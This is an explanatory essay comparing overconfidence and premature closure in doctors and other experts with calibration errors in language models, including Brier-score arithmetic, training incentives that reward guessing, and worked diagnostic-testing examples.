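# What studies of expert overconfidence and deliberation teach about AI reasoning failures

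## How people and language models reach an answer, and how confidence is scored

Experts sometimes settle on an answer before they have the information to support it, and sometimes state more confidence than their record warrants. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, especially in medicine. Language models, the AI systems that answer questions by producing words one after another, make errors that look much the same, and researchers describe them in terms that psychologists coined for people. The human findings may not hold for the models, and judging whether they do requires some background on how each arrives at an answer.

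A 34-year-old runner who worked in construction went to an emergency department twice with pain behind both knees, and both times the doctors blamed his muscles and joints and sent him home. On his third visit, a blood test showed a white cell count more than 35 times the normal upper limit, a sign of acute leukaemia. In *A Case Report of Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia Presenting as Bilateral Knee Pain*, Rosselli, Sanoja and Apicella (2026) name anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information) and premature closure (accepting an answer before enough information supports it) among the biases that can delay such a diagnosis.

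The model error comes from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 32 language models simulated patients with blood cancers and let each model request one piece of information at a time before committing to a diagnosis. One model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was given a patient with fever, cough, breathlessness and growing fatigue, and immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia. It did not request a blood count, which would have revealed acute leukaemia, although its plan listed one among the tests to order afterwards.

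In both cases a common illness explained the complaint well enough, and a cheap test that would have overturned the explanation was done late or not at all. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) apply the medical term to language models, where they define it as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty. The labels call for some caution. Rosselli and colleagues knew how their case ended when they wrote about it, and the verdict on Kimi K2 Thinking came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Braitsch and colleagues used as a grader and checked on a sample. Two similar errors may also have different causes.

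### Fast recall and slow checking

The usual explanation of the doctors' mistake draws on dual-process theory, a family of accounts that divide thinking into two kinds. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call them Type 1 and Type 2. Type 1 processes run automatically and do not use working memory, where a person holds and manipulates a few items at a time. Type 2 processes rely heavily on working memory because they involve hypothetical thinking, which means supposing that something is true while keeping that supposition separate from what one actually believes.

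In their version, a Type 1 process delivers a default answer first, and Type 2 thinking may or may not then intervene. A doctor who sees a labourer who runs and has sore knees thinks of joint strain without effort. To check that answer, the doctor has to suppose it is false, think of other conditions that would cause the same pain, and work out which test would tell them apart. Other theorists propose that the two kinds of process run side by side and compete, but a default followed by a possible correction most closely resembles the problem in diagnosis.

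Many readers know the distinction as "System 1" and "System 2". Evans and Stanovich dropped those names because the names suggest that the brain has exactly two systems. They also treat speed as typical of Type 1 thinking but not as part of its definition, so a quick answer isn't necessarily intuitive.

Slow thinking can fail too, and Evans and Stanovich list as a fallacy the popular reading of the theory that blames errors on the fast process and treats the slow one as the remedy. Working memory holds little, so a doctor who reasons carefully through a long case can lose track of a finding, and careful reasoning cannot supply a fact the doctor never learned. The runner's case does not fit the popular reading well either. On his earlier visits he had X-rays of the knees and an ultrasound scan of the legs, so the doctors did check something, but these tests stayed close to the complaint and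 could not have detected a blood disease.

Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results. Theory alone therefore does not predict whether extra thinking time makes people more accurate, and experiments are needed to find out.

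Some psychologists, including Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, reject the division between intuitive and deliberate thinking. They argue that both kinds of judgement follow rules and do not differ fundamentally. Evans and Stanovich concede that definitions of the two are often vague and that the listed features do not always occur together, but reply that a theory resting on working memory alone never required them to. The comparison with language models needs only the more modest claim that people often have an answer before they have examined it.

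### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a large neural network that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred runs. The same network produces the initial guess, any doubts about it and the final sentence, with no separate machinery for recalling an answer and checking it.

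Each pass involves a limited amount of computation, so it helps a model to write out its working. Asked for 17 times 24, a model that answers directly has to produce 408 in almost a single pass. If it first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, it only has to add two numbers already in the text. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one before answering. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of research on how these models work, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the gains come from the longer text and not from deeper computation on each token.

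Developers commonly train reasoning models in two stages, according to Hu and colleagues. The model first learns to imitate worked examples, and then learns by trial and reward. The second stage became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on problems with checkable answers. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, another program ran the model's code against test cases. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The responses grew longer during training, without any instruction to lengthen them.

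That reward depends only on the answer and the format, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect it. A model that declines to answer a solvable problem gets no credit for accuracy, while a guess might earn some. Developers also add other kinds of training, so this doesn't prove that a finished model will be overconfident. But calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, has to come from something other than this reward.

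Users can often set the length of the reasoning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides an effort setting that controls how many tokens a single model spends on a response. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude omits the chain of thought on simple tasks at the low level, almost always writes one at the high level, and has no constraint on depth at the top level. Such settings are convenient for experiments. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at low, standard and high effort. Because the base model was the same each time, differences in the scores could not come from what the model had learned.

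Raising a language model's effort setting makes the same network generate more text through the same process, and only measurement can show whether any of that text checks the first answer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) compares low effort to fast thinking and high effort to slow thinking, but adds that high-reasoning models still make systematic errors and that their deviations do not always match human ones. The comparison also rests on speed and effort, whereas Evans and Stanovich define their two types of thinking by the use of working memory.

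Researchers can repeat and vary a test on a language model in ways they can't with a person. A doctor who has diagnosed a case can't forget having seen it, so psychologists have to compare different doctors, or a first attempt with a second. A researcher can give a model the identical case a hundred times, change one line of it, or cut a chain of thought in the middle and let the model continue from there. The answers will vary because tokens are picked with some randomness, and this variation is informative. Partly for this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues put every question to every model three times.

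People and models also differ in memory. A person has to keep the patient's history and their own earlier notes in mind or look them up again, whereas a model's notes and the history normally remain in the text it processes at each step. This removes one human cause of error, though perhaps not completely. In the experiment by Braitsch and colleagues, the accumulated record of a case could exceed 10,000 tokens. They cite earlier evidence that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long text, so a finding can be in the text and still not affect the answer.

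Fatigue is another difference between people and models. The one human volunteer in *ConfidenceBench* answered 200 questions in a single session at a minute each, which comes to more than three hours. A model that receives each question as a fresh query is in the same condition for the last question as for the first. If a model's work gets worse over a long exchange, the cause must be the length or content of the text, not tiredness.

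### Scoring confidence

Studying overconfidence requires a measure of confidence and a record of which answers were right. The simplest way to measure confidence, in people or models, is to ask how confident they are. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a reasoning model's output as a chain of thought, an answer and a stated probability that the answer is correct. The model generates the probability last, based on everything before it, so the stated confidence is also generated text. It may partly reflect the wording of the request, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge, and need not correspond to any quantity inside the network.

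A person or model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. The simplest summary of miscalibration is the calibration gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

The Brier score is calculated by finding (p − y)² for each answer separately, then averaging over all the answers. Here p is the stated probability that the answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

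Suppose someone gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. The calibration gap is 90 minus 70, or 20 points. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.25. If the same person had stated 70% confidence for every answer, each right answer would have added 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, for a score of 0.21.

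The improvement follows from the formula for the score. If accuracy is a and the stated confidence is always p, the Brier score equals (p − a)² + a(1 − a). The speaker can't change the second term once the answers are in, and the first is zero only when p equals a. Here overconfidence added (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 to the score. In general, people minimize their expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

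The calibration gap can be zero even for someone who is poorly calibrated, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Researchers therefore often report the expected calibration error as well. They sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, take the absolute gap in each band, and average these gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The result depends somewhat on where they draw the bands. The expected calibration error is also zero for someone who states 70% confidence on every answer and gets 70% right, even though that confidence gives no hint about which answers to distrust. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore separates calibration from failure prediction, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

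The Brier score improves with both. In the last row of the table, the same 70 right answers come with two levels of confidence, and each level matches the share of answers given at that level that are right.

| Confidence stated on 100 answers, 70 of them right | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 20 points | 0.25 |
| 70% on all | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 |

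The volunteer in *ConfidenceBench* answered 70.5% of the questions correctly. Stating 70.5% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.21, but the volunteer scored 0.105 by being more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones. The questions made this fairly easy, because they mixed arithmetic with deliberately unknowable items, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable, because some sets make it easier than others to tell which answers are likely to be right. A useful baseline is 0.25, the score from stating 50% confidence every time.

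Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did worse than that baseline. They had the model choose open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 conjectures that survived an audit, its mean forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved 9 (10.3%), giving a calibration gap of 51 points and a Brier score of 0.351. The model made these forecasts before it began work, which is different from judging its confidence in a finished answer. The selection probably also widened the gap, because choosing problems with high forecasts tends to favor forecasts that are too high.

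The forecasts still helped distinguish the conjectures the model resolved from those it did not. In a randomly chosen pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, and 5 of the remaining 70. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to estimate how many the model would resolve.

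## Overconfidence in experts and in language models

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predicted that it would resolve far more conjectures than it did, which is one kind of overconfidence. People can also rank themselves too high among their colleagues, or be too sure of a particular fact. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) gives these mistakes separate names because the same person often makes one of them and the reverse of another on the same test.

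### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overestimation means believing that one did better, or will do better, than the facts support, as when a student who got three out of ten quiz questions right thinks she got five. Overplacement means wrongly believing that one did better than other people. Overprecision means being too certain that a belief is accurate. Psychologists usually measure overprecision by asking people for a range, such as one they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

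On hard tests people tend to overestimate their scores yet believe they did worse than others. On easy tests they underestimate their scores and believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy can explain this without assuming that people are vain. A student leaves a quiz with only a rough impression of how she did, so a sensible estimate of her score lies between that impression and the score she expected beforehand.

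Suppose a student expected everyone to get about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it was hard and everyone got 2. If her impression of her own score is accurate on average and she weights it equally with her earlier expectation, she will estimate that she got 3.5. She knows less about the other students, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5, say 4.25. She has overestimated her own score by 1.5 points and also thinks she did worse than the rest. With the same weights, after an easy quiz on which everyone got 9, she would estimate 7 for herself and 6 for the others.

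A gap between confidence and accuracy on hard questions therefore doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. This matters for research on doctors and on language models, because researchers in both fields like to use hard questions.

In principle, researchers could measure all three kinds of overconfidence in a language model. They could ask the model how many of its last 50 answers were right to measure overestimation, or ask for 90% ranges around numerical answers to measure overprecision. Overplacement is harder to measure, because a model usually has no information about how other models did on the same questions. Most studies instead ask the model how likely each answer is to be right. About three quarters of studies of overestimation in people use this method too, and Moore and Healy point out that it can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe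 is a liqueur and not a precious stone overestimates their performance on that question and is also too certain of a belief. Most of the experiments below measure a mixture of the two.

### Experiments on people

In 1965, Stuart Oskamp ran one of the earliest and best-known experiments on overconfidence. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes it. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates read about Joseph Kidd, a 29-year-old war veteran. The case came in four parts: a brief introduction, his childhood, his education and his army service. After each part, they answered the same 25 questions about him, each with five options, and said how confident they were.

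The readers' accuracy rose from 26% after the first part to 28% after the last, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Guessing would have given 20% accuracy. The readers were only slightly overconfident when they knew almost nothing about Kidd, and became badly overconfident as they learned more. Oskamp used a single case, and the later parts may have contained little that helped with the questions, in which case the readers did not notice this.

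One possible cause of overconfidence is that people who lean towards an answer look mainly for reasons to support it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested this on 73 volunteers recruited through a student newspaper. The volunteers answered ten two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that each answer was right. Before answering another ten questions, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option and rated the strength of each reason.

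On the ordinary questions, the volunteers were 72.0% confident on average and 62.9% right, a gap of 9.1 points. When they listed reasons first, confidence fell to 69.7% and accuracy rose to 66.9%, leaving a gap of 2.8 points. The rise in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

The improvement might have come from practice, since everyone had answered the ordinary questions first, or from the extra effort. Koriat and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 200 new volunteers. They chose an answer, wrote one reason for it, one reason against it or one of each, and then stated their confidence.

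| What volunteers wrote after choosing | Calibration gap on ordinary questions | Calibration gap when writing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One reason for the answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One reason against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a reason in favour changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of one anyway. Only writing a reason against produced a statistically reliable improvement, and it was modest. An index that averages the squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level fell from 0.015 to 0.009. The drop in the overall gap between confidence and accuracy could have been chance. People also found the task hard. Eleven of the 66 volunteers asked to argue against themselves wrote only or mostly reasons in favour.

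Listing reasons why they might fail may not make professionals better calibrated about real cases. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) followed 481 American lawyers, each of whom named a minimum goal for a case that was heading to trial and estimated the chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Some of them had to list reasons why they might fail, but this did not improve their calibration, perhaps because they had already thought of the obvious objections.

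A doctor's confidence affects whether the doctor orders another test or asks a colleague. In 2005 Charles Friedman and colleagues gave nine difficult written cases each to 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists (specialists in adult medicine). They measured confidence by asking how likely each person would be to seek help. Confidence matched correctness in 64% of cases for the faculty, 63% for the residents and 78% for the students, according to *You think the diagnosis is correct*, in Today's Hospitalist.

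The difficulty of the cases probably explains much of the students' lead, since someone who expects to fail on very hard cases will usually be right. In all three groups, most mismatches were underconfidence. Overconfidence made up 41% of mismatches among residents, 36% among faculty and 25% among students.

Meyer and colleagues found more one-sided results in 2013. They gave 118 American internists two easier and two harder cases, revealing each in stages from the patient's history to the definitive test. The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence on a ten-point scale was 7.2 for the easier cases and only slightly lower, 6.4, for the harder ones. If the scale is read as a percentage, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

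More confident internists asked for fewer further tests. Credentialing Resource Center's *Physicians' diagnostic overconfidence may be harming patients* reports that the internists wanted more reference material on the harder cases but were no more likely to seek a second opinion. In an interview in *Bold and Wrong*, from the medical insurer CRICO, Meyer doubts that anyone has taught doctors to assess themselves in this way.

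When people get only 6% of cases right, almost any level of confidence is too high. Moore and Healy's theory predicts overestimation on cases this hard, because doctors who usually diagnose correctly don't expect a case that nearly everyone gets wrong. The theory also predicts underconfidence on easy material, and *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* found it in a survey of anaesthesiology residents. The residents answered 80.9% of the items correctly but marked only 64.2% of their answers as confident. Even so, about half of them were confident in at least one wrong answer.

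Seniority does not consistently predict overconfidence. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, a study in which people matched images to diagnoses, medical students were the most overconfident group. They got fewer images right than the residents but were about as confident.

Results also differ on whether doctors feel less sure when they are wrong. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment on internal medicine residents, confidence was about 0.9 standard deviations higher for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, median confidence was 8 out of 10 both for the 60 cases that physicians solved and for the 51 that they got wrong. Physicians in the endocrinology study could not have used their confidence to decide which cases to check again.

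### Why weather forecasters do better

Weather forecasters are the usual example of experts whose confidence is about right. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined American forecasts in the 1970s and found that rain fell about as often as the forecasters' stated probabilities implied. Glenn Brier published the Brier score, a way to check probability forecasts, in a meteorological journal in 1950.

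Weather forecasters' work helps them learn how confident to be. A forecaster gives a probability of rain, learns the next day whether it rained, and repeats this with each forecast. The forecast doesn't change the weather, so the result is a fair test of it. A doctor who sends a patient home with a strained knee often can't tell whether the patient recovered or went to another hospital. Treatment also makes it harder to judge a diagnosis by its outcome, because a patient who improves on antibiotics may have had a virus that would have cleared up anyway.

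Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied skilled intuition in firefighters and others. In 2009 they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together to find out where they disagreed. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They contrasted anaesthetists, who see the effects of their actions at once, with radiologists, who often don't find out whether they read a scan correctly. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not good evidence that the expert is right.

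Kahneman and Klein were writing about skill, and good calibration may take much less practice. Koriat and colleagues describe a training study in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 12 people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with feedback on their calibration after each session. Overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The trainees could hardly have learned much about the subject matter in that time, so they had probably learned to state lower confidence. But the improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, so a general habit of stating lower confidence is not the whole explanation.

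This helps to explain why the lawyers were overconfident even though they find out how their cases end. The verdict may come a year or more after the forecast, and few lawyers write down a probability to compare with it later. A lawyer can finish dozens of cases without learning how often they were right when they felt 80% certain.

Comparing forecasters with doctors probably makes feedback seem more important than it is. Murphy and Winkler studied everyday forecasts, most of them on ordinary days, whereas Friedman and Meyer chose difficult cases. A fair comparison would require asking doctors for probabilities about their usual patients and then following up those patients.

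### When the answer is the model's own

Language models can be well calibrated in one sense before developers turn them into assistants. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers and human preferences to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind the public uses. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and measured confidence directly from the probabilities each model assigned to the four answer letters.

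The base models had expected calibration errors between 0.04 and 0.10. The instruction-tuned versions, used in the normal chat format, had errors between 0.11 and 0.42, although they answered about 5% more of the questions correctly. Most of the increase in error came from the additional training, and a smaller part from the chat format.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave it. They showed each model a question with an answer, placed either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. When the answer appeared as the model's own, confidence was higher by an average of 16 to 27 points across the six models, depending on how the researchers asked, and calibration was worse. Language models are known to agree with users too readily, but that tendency would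 have raised their confidence in the user's answers instead.

In this test, the researchers supplied the model's "own" answer. They placed each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, so three of the four were wrong and the model might never have chosen them. A consistent model would give the four options confidences that add up to 100%. The average totals were between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The researchers also asked for a percentage for "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, and this slight difference in wording may account for part of the effect.

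The effect also appeared on questions without a list of options, with average differences of 8 to 20 points across mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and exam questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed it too, with differences of 8 to 22 points on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, in which the effect could be smaller or larger. The forecasts from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra can't show which, because the model had no answer of its own to defend when it made them.

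Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, because a model is more likely to produce answers it assigns a high probability, but it is a mistake when someone else has put the answer in the model's output.

The result resembles what Koriat and colleagues found in people, who defend an answer once they have chosen it. The cause is probably different, because Koriat and colleagues blamed a one-sided search for reasons. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used prompts for the open models in which the rating comes straight after the question, with no written reasoning where such a search could occur. A similar search might happen inside the network, but their experiment could not detect it.

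### Phrases that go with high confidence

When a model does write out its reasoning, researchers can compare the wording with the model's final confidence. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, did this for nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and reading comprehension. They added the words "So, the answer is" after each chain of thought and recorded the probability that the model gave to its preferred option. They then fitted a regression that predicted this probability from the phrases in the chain of thought, keeping only the phrases that helped the prediction.

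Some of the results are unsurprising. In a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, "really stuck" and a statement that the model had exhausted the possibilities both predicted low confidence. In Nvidia's Nemotron, "final answer" predicted high confidence. More surprisingly, some phrases that sound like doubt also predicted high confidence. In both the Qwen and Llama versions of DeepSeek-R1, confidence tended to be higher when the model had named an answer and then written "wait, let me".

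When a model writes "wait" in its reasoning, it may already have an answer to return to, although a reader might take the word as a sign of doubt. Developers sometimes insert the word to make a model reason for longer. This often improves accuracy, but it could also affect the model's confidence in ways they did not intend.

A regression can't show whether the phrases cause the confidence or only accompany it. Ozaki and colleagues therefore told each model to avoid the five phrases that best predicted high confidence, and in a separate test told it to use them. Avoiding the phrases reduced the expected calibration error in seven of the nine models, and Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases affect confidence. If so, telling the models to use the phrases should have increased the error, but it reduced the error in five of the nine. Any unusual instruction about wording might change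 a model's confidence.

The largest improvements in calibration can be misleading. In the Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, avoiding the phrases cut the calibration error from 0.245 to 0.079, but accuracy fell from 62% to 25%, about what guessing would give. A model that guesses can be well calibrated if it has low confidence in its guesses, but it isn't useful. Qwen3 is a better example, because its calibration error fell from 0.198 to 0.166 while its accuracy rose from 76% to 83%. But using the phrases helped Qwen3 almost as much as avoiding them.

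The same phrase could predict high confidence in one model and low confidence in another, so nobody can compile a general list of overconfident phrases. The study shows that hesitant wording in a chain of thought is a poor guide to how sure the model is of its answer.

### Rewarding guesses

The difference between base models and instruction-tuned ones is plausibly due to what each kind of training rewards. When a model learns to predict text, its penalty depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so the model does best by assigning each token the probability that the evidence supports.

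A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one favors always giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B has a 40% chance. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always answers A, its expected reward is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of answering A towards 100%, while A is still right only 60% of the time. If that probability is read as confidence, the model looks overconfident by 40 points. But the model may not have acquired any false belief, because the probability now reflects a decision about what to answer.

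The same reward also favours a guess over an admission of ignorance. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks and many school exams do too. They proposed deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average. The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Models also choose an answer when none of the options is right, perhaps because of the same incentive.

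The incentive to guess doesn't fully explain why models overstate their confidence when asked. A reward that ignores stated confidence corrects neither overstatement nor understatement, so something else must make the statements too high. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention two possible causes from earlier research. The systems that score answers during training learn from human preferences and may favour answers that sound confident, whether or not they are right. Models may also copy the way people express confidence in writing.

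Results from base models, which had not yet had any training that rewarded guesses, give some support to the idea of copying. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked these models to state their confidence as a percentage, the calibration errors were between 0.17 and 0.52, although the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters were well calibrated. But base models are bad at following instructions, so they may simply have answered the question about confidence poorly.

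All six of the reasoning models that Ozaki and colleagues tested were overconfident. The feedback explanation for calibration in people seems at first to predict the opposite, because a reasoning model in training gets immediate, unambiguous feedback on more problems than any forecaster does in a career. If quick and clear feedback were enough, reasoning models should be among the best-calibrated experts in the world.

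The two explanations fit together if feedback improves calibration when it depends on the probability itself. Weather forecasters find out how their stated probabilities compare with the weather, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's volunteers found out how theirs compared with the right answers. A base model gets equivalent feedback for every token it predicts. A reasoning model trained with a right-or-wrong reward gets feedback only on whether its answer was correct, like a lawyer who hears the verdict but never recorded a forecast. Developers can test this idea by making the reward depend on stated confidence as well.

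Incentives explain less about overconfidence in people. Some professionals do gain by sounding sure. NASA's estimate of the space shuttle's risk implied one accident in about three centuries of daily launches, and *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* raises the possibility that the agency needed to appear confident, though it may have believed the figure. But Koriat and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which people were overconfident even though they had a reason to be careful. They were willing to bet money on answers they called certain, and about 20% of those answers were wrong.

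Neither explanation accounts for models' higher confidence in their own answers. A reward for guessing gives a model no obvious reason to rate the same answer higher when it appears in the model's turn than in the user's, and missing feedback would affect both ratings alike. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model counts its own authorship as evidence, which would explain the difference. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the answer in its turn was put there at random. If the suggestion is right and the model can use that information, most of the extra confidence should disappear.

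## Premature closure in medical diagnosis

Meyer and colleagues found that doctors who feel sure of a diagnosis tend to ask for fewer tests. These doctors may stop before the evidence supports their diagnosis, which writers on diagnostic error call premature closure. These writers also name several similar mistakes, and they often use more than one of these names for the same case.

### Four mistakes and one patient

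*An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a woman who came to an emergency department with a cough, weight loss, and breathlessness that had worsened over two months. A blood marker that rises in heart failure was high, and the first radiologist to read her chest X-ray thought it showed congested blood vessels. The emergency doctor handed her over to the ward as a patient with heart failure.

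Treatment for heart failure barely helped. On the third day two junior doctors suggested a lung disease instead, and the senior doctor dismissed the idea. On the fourth day her old records arrived and showed that she had been taking infliximab, a drug that suppresses the immune system. A heart scan came back normal, and a CT scan of her chest showed countless tiny nodules. She had tuberculosis throughout her lungs. Doctors also found a large clot in the arteries of her lungs, a pulmonary embolism, and she died two weeks later.

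Each new doctor anchored on the words "heart failure" in the handover, giving them too much weight. The team also showed confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a favoured answer and neglect evidence against it. They relied on the blood marker and the X-ray and passed over the weight loss, which did not fit the diagnosis.

Premature closure happened when the team treated the question as settled. The patient's problem list on admission gave heart failure with no alternatives. The doctors had ordered the heart scan on the first day, but the result got lost in a queue, and they carried on without it. Doctors can therefore close prematurely even after ordering the right test, by acting as if a missing result could not matter.

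*Error and discrepancy in radiology* defines satisfaction of search as the tendency to stop looking for further abnormalities after finding a probable diagnosis. The usual example is a radiologist who spots one lesion and misses a second. It may have happened here too, since the first radiologist reported congestion and a more senior one later noted faint, scattered opacities as well. Mull and colleagues don't use the term, though, and the first radiologist may have seen the opacities and considered them unimportant. A clearer example would be a doctor who found this woman's tuberculosis and never looked for the clot. That doctor's first answer would have been correct, whereas in premature closure the first answer lacks support.

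Anchoring and premature closure tend to occur together. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* reports that doctors who anchored were also more likely to close prematurely, and Mull and colleagues write that anchoring and confirmation bias can lead to premature closure. The mistakes can also occur separately. A doctor may anchor on a first impression but still order every sensible test, or weigh each finding fairly but stop one test too soon.

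### When another test is worth having

Judging that a doctor stopped too soon requires a standard for when to stop, and decision theory provides one. The value of a test is the loss a doctor should expect from diagnosing now, minus the loss they should expect from diagnosing after seeing the result. The doctor should order the test if that value outweighs its expense, delay and risk combined.

Doctors sometimes confuse pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a history of blood clots whose doctors had paused a blood thinner. Three days later the patient had sharp chest pain, followed by breathlessness and fever. The doctors suspected pneumonia, found no sign of it on an X-ray, and decided to wait. Later that day the patient fainted, and a CT scan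 showed clots in both lungs.

Suppose a doctor faces a simpler version of this choice. The patient has an 80% chance of having pneumonia and a 20% chance of having an embolism. Two tests are available, and each is positive in 90% of patients with an embolism and 30% of patients with pneumonia. Among patients with the same disease, the results of the two tests are independent. A wrong diagnosis causes a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, and a right one causes no loss.

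With no tests, the doctor should diagnose pneumonia and will be wrong 20% of the time, so the expected loss is 20. Of 1,000 such patients, 800 have pneumonia and 200 have an embolism. If they all have one test, and it comes back positive for 240 of the patients with pneumonia and 180 of those with an embolism, pneumonia remains more likely after a positive result, at 57%, and is even more likely after a negative one. The doctor will diagnose pneumonia whatever the test shows, so the expected loss stays at 20 and the test looks worthless.

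With both tests, the same 1,000 patients divide like this:

| Results | Embolisms | Pneumonias | Better diagnosis | Patients misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 162 | 72 | Embolism | 72 |
| One positive | 36 | 336 | Pneumonia | 36 |
| Both negative | 2 | 392 | Pneumonia | 2 |

The doctor now misdiagnoses 110 patients instead of 200, and the expected loss falls from 20 to 11. The pair of tests is therefore worth 9, although either one alone is worth nothing. The odds of an embolism start at 1 to 4, and each positive result triples them. One positive result raises the odds to 3 to 4, which is still below even, and a second raises them to 9 to 4.

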